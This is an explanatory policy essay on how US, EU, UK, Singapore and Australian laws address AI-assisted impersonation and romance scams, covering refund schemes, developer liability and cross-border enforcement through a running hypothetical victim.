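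Scams are already illegal, so a new law banning AI scams adds little. A law can add more by giving banks, phone companies and advertising platforms a reason to stop scams, because these companies are much easier to find than scammers.

### The FTC's impersonation rule

In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, adopted a rule against posing as a government body or business, or falsely claiming to act for one. According to the agency, such conduct had always broken the FTC Act, but the rule lets it seek civil penalties and refunds for victims. A 2021 Supreme Court decision had ended its usual way of getting refunds.

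By October 2026, the agency had taken down 19 websites that imitated its own and won more than $80 million for consumers since the rule took effect, according to Newsroom America. People reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020 (FTC (2026) data). The money won over about two and a half years equals roughly 2 per cent of the losses reported in 2025.

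The rule doesn't cover someone who poses as Ruth's sister. In March 2024, the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) proposed to ban the impersonation of individuals as well. It would also have made suppliers liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an impostor would use their goods or services. Legal Dive pointed out that this clause could have reached companies that make AI tools, as well as payment platforms that help impostors collect money. Several commenters on an earlier version complained that it was unclear when the clause would apply, and some wanted it limited to suppliers who knew about the impersonation.

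In December 2024, the FTC decided not to pursue supplier liability "at this time" and scheduled a hearing on the proposed ban on impersonating individuals. It seems not to have adopted that ban by September 2026, when the rule still had its old title. The proposal would have changed the title.

That month the FTC (2026) asked the public whether the rule should address platforms' role in promoting impersonation scams. The agency is interested in ad optimization, in which a platform learns who responds to an advertisement and shows it to similar people. When the advertiser is a scammer, this finds likely victims. According to Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads*, the agency is concerned that such tools let technology companies "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, told the agency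 on 30 November that platforms should verify who is buying these services, refuse to sell them to confirmed impersonators and keep records of the ads.

A notice of this kind comes before a draft rule, so platforms have no new duty yet. Even a strict rule would not cover Daniel, who wrote to Ruth directly. It would be more effective against the fake dating agency, which found its targets through social media advertisements.

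### AI voices and the bills in Congress

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone services, ruled in February 2024 that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under a 1991 law on robocalls. Callers generally need the recipient's prior consent to use one, and people who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. Shortly before the ruling, voters in New Hampshire received calls that used a clone of President Biden's voice. The FCC fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million, and the phone company that transmitted them paid $1 million. Both were in the United States and easy to identify, unlike most people who clone a relative's voice to demand bail money.

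The FCC's ruling on AI voices is also less secure than it was. In 2025 the Supreme Court held that trial courts need not follow the agency's reading of the robocall law, so a judge could disagree with it about AI voices. Congress could settle the question by writing the FCC's reading into the statute, as one of three pending bills would do.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced the *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2025) after impostors had imitated Marco Rubio and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The bill would raise the maximum fine to $1 million for mail or wire fraud committed "with the assistance of artificial intelligence", $2 million for bank fraud and $1 million for posing as a federal officer. It would leave the maximum prison terms unchanged at 20, 30 and three years respectively, although congress.wiki's summary of the bill mentions longer ones.

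A federal court can already fine an individual $250,000 for a felony, or twice the gain or loss if that is more. A new limit of $1 million would therefore raise the maximum only when the fraud involved less than $500,000. To get the higher fine, prosecutors would also have to prove that the offender used AI, which is hard to do from the text of a message.

Senators Amy Klobuchar and Shelley Moore Capito's *Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act* (2025) would ban copying anyone's image or voice with intent to defraud. It would also ban giving "substantial assistance" to an impostor if the helper knew or should have known what the impostor was doing, much like the clause the FTC set aside. Anyone who used AI to imitate a human in a call or text message would have to disclose it at the start. The ban on copying individuals leaves out writing style, so it would not cover a text message written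 in the style of Ruth's sister, although the message would still be fraud.

The *AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026*, from Senators Tim Sheehy and Lisa Blunt Rochester, would punish fraud by "digital impersonation" with up to three years in prison. Unusually, it covers imaginary people as well as real ones, so a generated video of Daniel would count. But it applies only to pictures, video and sound, and only if a reasonable person could not tell them from real ones. It would not cover weeks of model-written messages, or a clumsy fake that still fooled somebody. Supporters include Microsoft, AARP and the Bank Policy Institute, according to the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester.

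None of the three seems close to passing. *Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act* (congress.wiki and wtfvote.us) showed no movement on the first two by June 2026, and in August *AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026* (PRIA) still listed the third as only introduced. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven other AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

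Heavier penalties would probably deter few scammers, because so few expect to be caught. If one offender in 1,000 served a 20-year sentence, the average punishment would be about a week in prison. Raising the chance of conviction to one in 100 would deter far more scammers than raising the fine.

A fourth bill, the GUARD Act, addresses that weakness and has made more progress. The House passed it in September 2026 (Reddick, 2026, *House passes bill to equip local law enforcement with scam-fighting tools*). It would let local police spend existing federal grants on fraud analysts, training and software for tracing cryptocurrency. Romance-baiting cases are often too small for federal investigators and too technical for local police. The bill is not specific to AI, which may be an advantage because nobody has to prove that a model was involved.

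### The EU's duty to disclose an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. A provider is whoever develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The duty doesn't apply where the AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Deployers, the organisations that use a system, have a separate duty to label deepfakes. The fine for breaking either duty can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

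An honest bank will add the notice to its help desk because the bank is easy to trace and has money to lose. The people running a scam compound have already accepted the risk of prosecution for fraud, so they are unlikely to worry about a missing notice. The duty may not apply when a person only uses a model to draft or translate.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which requires companies to tell people when they are chatting with an AI, is most useful against businesses that fall between honest companies and outright criminals, such as the studio whose dating apps passed off thousands of AI personas as real people. A prosecutor would have to show what the studio intended in order to prove fraud, but a regulator would need to show only that an AI was chatting with users in the EU who had not been told. A breach would also give app stores a clear reason to remove the apps.

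If every honest chatbot announces itself, people may start to assume that anyone who doesn't is human, which would make a scammer's bot seem more trustworthy. The labelling duty could also hamper the chatbots that pose as victims to collect scammers' bank details. Article 50 exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, but a university or private company running such a chatbot may lack that authorisation.

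### When the victim sends the money herself

Ruth's savings are gone long before anyone identifies Daniel. US federal law requires banks to refund most electronic transfers that a thief makes without the customer's permission, but generally not those a customer makes because someone deceived her. Several other places now make companies bear part of that loss or give them a duty to prevent it.

The United Kingdom has gone furthest in making payment firms bear the loss. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund people who are tricked into paying a fraudster. The rules cover domestic bank transfers by consumers, small charities and very small businesses. The limit is £85,000 per claim, and the firm may deduct up to £100. The victim's bank normally pays within five working days and recovers half from the firm that received the money. If Ruth had made such a transfer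 of £40,000, she would get back at least £39,900, and each firm would bear about half.

The bank can refuse to reimburse a customer who took part in the fraud. It can also refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, unless they were especially vulnerable to the scam. The regulator had planned to cap reimbursement at £415,000 but lowered the cap to £85,000 shortly before the rules began. Only 411 of more than 250,000 cases in 2023 involved more than £85,000, though the victims in those cases are the people who lose their life savings.

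In the first three months of the new rules, victims got back about 86 per cent of the money lost in eligible claims, compared with roughly two-thirds of losses in 2023 under a voluntary code. The newer figure excludes payments outside the rules, so the true improvement is smaller than the gap between the two figures.

The evidence that the rules prevent fraud is weaker. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported that cases of this kind fell by 8 per cent in the first half of 2025 from a year earlier, while losses rose by 12 per cent to £257.5 million. Scammers may have moved to fewer, larger frauds, and losses might have risen faster without the rules. There is no comparison group because the rules took effect nationwide on the same day.

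Splitting the loss gives both firms a reason to prevent fraud, including the one whose customer is a money mule, but it also weakens each firm's incentive. Suppose a check costs 60p per payment and prevents £1 of fraud on average. A bank that bore the whole loss would make the check, but a bank that bears half saves only 50p and may not. Critics of the rules worry more that refunds will make customers careless, although few people would knowingly risk their savings because they might get a refund.

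Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, makes companies pay only if they fail to meet specific duties. For example, a bank must wait 12 hours after someone activates a new digital security token before allowing high-risk actions, and it must let customers freeze their accounts at any hour. Phone companies must block text messages from unauthorised senders. If the bank has failed in a duty, it bears the whole loss. If the bank has met its duties but the phone company has not, the phone company pays. If both have complied, the victim gets nothing under the framework.

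These rules are precise, so companies know what to do, but they cover only phishing in which the scammer obtains login details and moves the money himself. They exclude victims of romance-baiting, who make the payments themselves. To protect those victims, Singapore has since July 2025 let police order banks to restrict a person's account, for 30 days at a time, if the police reasonably believe that person is about to pay a scammer. This could protect Ruth while she still believes in the gold, but it lets the police overrule an adult about her own money.

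Reported scam losses in Singapore fell by about 13 per cent in the first half of 2025, to S$456 million. The framework can't account for much of the fall, since phishing makes up only a small part of total losses.

Australia passed its Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. It lets the government place duties on banks, phone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams, with penalties that can exceed A$50 million. Victims have no automatic right to a refund, but they can seek compensation from a company that failed in its duties, through its complaints process and then an ombudsman. Several companies may share the cost. The duties apply only after the government designates a sector, and it was still consulting on designations at the end of 2025. Australians' reported losses had already fallen by 26 per cent in 2024, to A$2.03 billion, so any later fall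 may partly continue a trend that began before the law.

In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on new payment rules that will apply after a transition period. Banks will have to refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank, provided the customers report the fraud to the police. A bank that lacks adequate fraud prevention will also be liable for customers' losses. A bank that has refunded a victim can recover the money from a platform that knew about the fraudulent content and left it up. The platform rule matters because many scams begin online and banks deal with them only at the end.

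| Place | Who may have to pay | Would it cover Ruth's deposits with Daniel? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Sending and receiving payment firms, half each | Yes, up to £85,000, if she paid his account by domestic bank transfer |
| Singapore | The bank, or else the phone company, if it broke a listed duty | No, because she made the payments |
| Australia | Any designated company that failed in its duties | Possibly, once the duties apply |
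| European Union | The bank, and sometimes a platform | Probably only if her bank's fraud prevention was inadequate |

None of these schemes requires the victim to show that AI was involved, so they will work equally well no matter how much models write. They also share a gap in covering money that victims first move to their own accounts. If Ruth buys cryptocurrency in her own account and then sends it to Daniel, the British rules don't cover her, because her bank transfer went to an account she controlled.

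### Should the developer of the model pay?

The case for making developers liable is that a company hosting a model can detect and ban scammers but may lose customers if it is strict. If it had to compensate victims, better monitoring would save it money.

Making developers fully liable for every scam would be hard to justify, however. Suppose a developer handles 100 million translation requests a month, and one in a million helps a scammer take $40,000. Covering those losses would cost $4 million a month, or 4 cents per request, which may be more than the developer charges for a short translation. The developer could then raise prices for honest users or refuse to translate affectionate messages and payment reminders.

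It would also pay for losses that Daniel could have caused without a model. Ruth would face a different difficulty in court, because the company she would be suing owns the records that could show whether Daniel used the model.

Liability is harder to assign for open-weight models because a company that publishes a model can't monitor or recall the copies. Making it pay for their misuse would come close to banning publication. Exempting it would give developers a legal reason to publish models rather than host them, even though a developer that hosts its model might catch scammers using it.

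A rule based on knowledge avoids the worst of this. Under the "substantial assistance" clause in Klobuchar and Capito's bill, a developer that translates one message for Daniel would probably owe nothing. The developer would be in a much weaker position if WhatsApp had told it that Daniel's account belonged to a scam network and it had kept the account open. The words "should reasonably know" leave courts to decide how hard a company has to look. They could also discourage monitoring, if a developer that investigates more learns more and so risks more liability. The law could prevent this by setting a minimum level of monitoring and protecting companies that meet it.

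Existing law offers victims little help. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from most claims over content that other people provide, but how far it protects a company whose model wrote the text is unsettled. A House Democrat has circulated a draft bill that would make it easier to sue AI developers for harm, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The EU's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for money lost to a scam. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability.

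### When the offender is in another country

Sheehy and Blunt Rochester's bill would give US courts jurisdiction over AI impersonation committed abroad. It would also have the FTC list the ten countries where most such fraud against Americans originates and allow it to seek agreements with them. US prosecutors could then file charges, but authorities in Cambodia or Myanmar would still have to make the arrests. Where local officials profit from scam compounds, a treaty may change little. The United Nations convention on cybercrime, which opened for signature in October 2025, would require members to preserve and share electronic evidence, but it takes effect only after 40 countries ratify it.

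Courts can sometimes confiscate the proceeds of a scam even when the offender hasn't been caught. In October 2025, US prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group, with running scam compounds that used forced labour. He was still at large, but prosecutors had control of about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth some $15 billion, and asked a court to order its forfeiture. The company denied wrongdoing. Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China rather than the United States.

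The people easiest to arrest in a raid are the workers typing the messages, and many of them are trafficking victims. A law that punishes whoever used AI to deceive Ruth could send a captive worker to prison, while the person who set his targets and kept the money is in another country.
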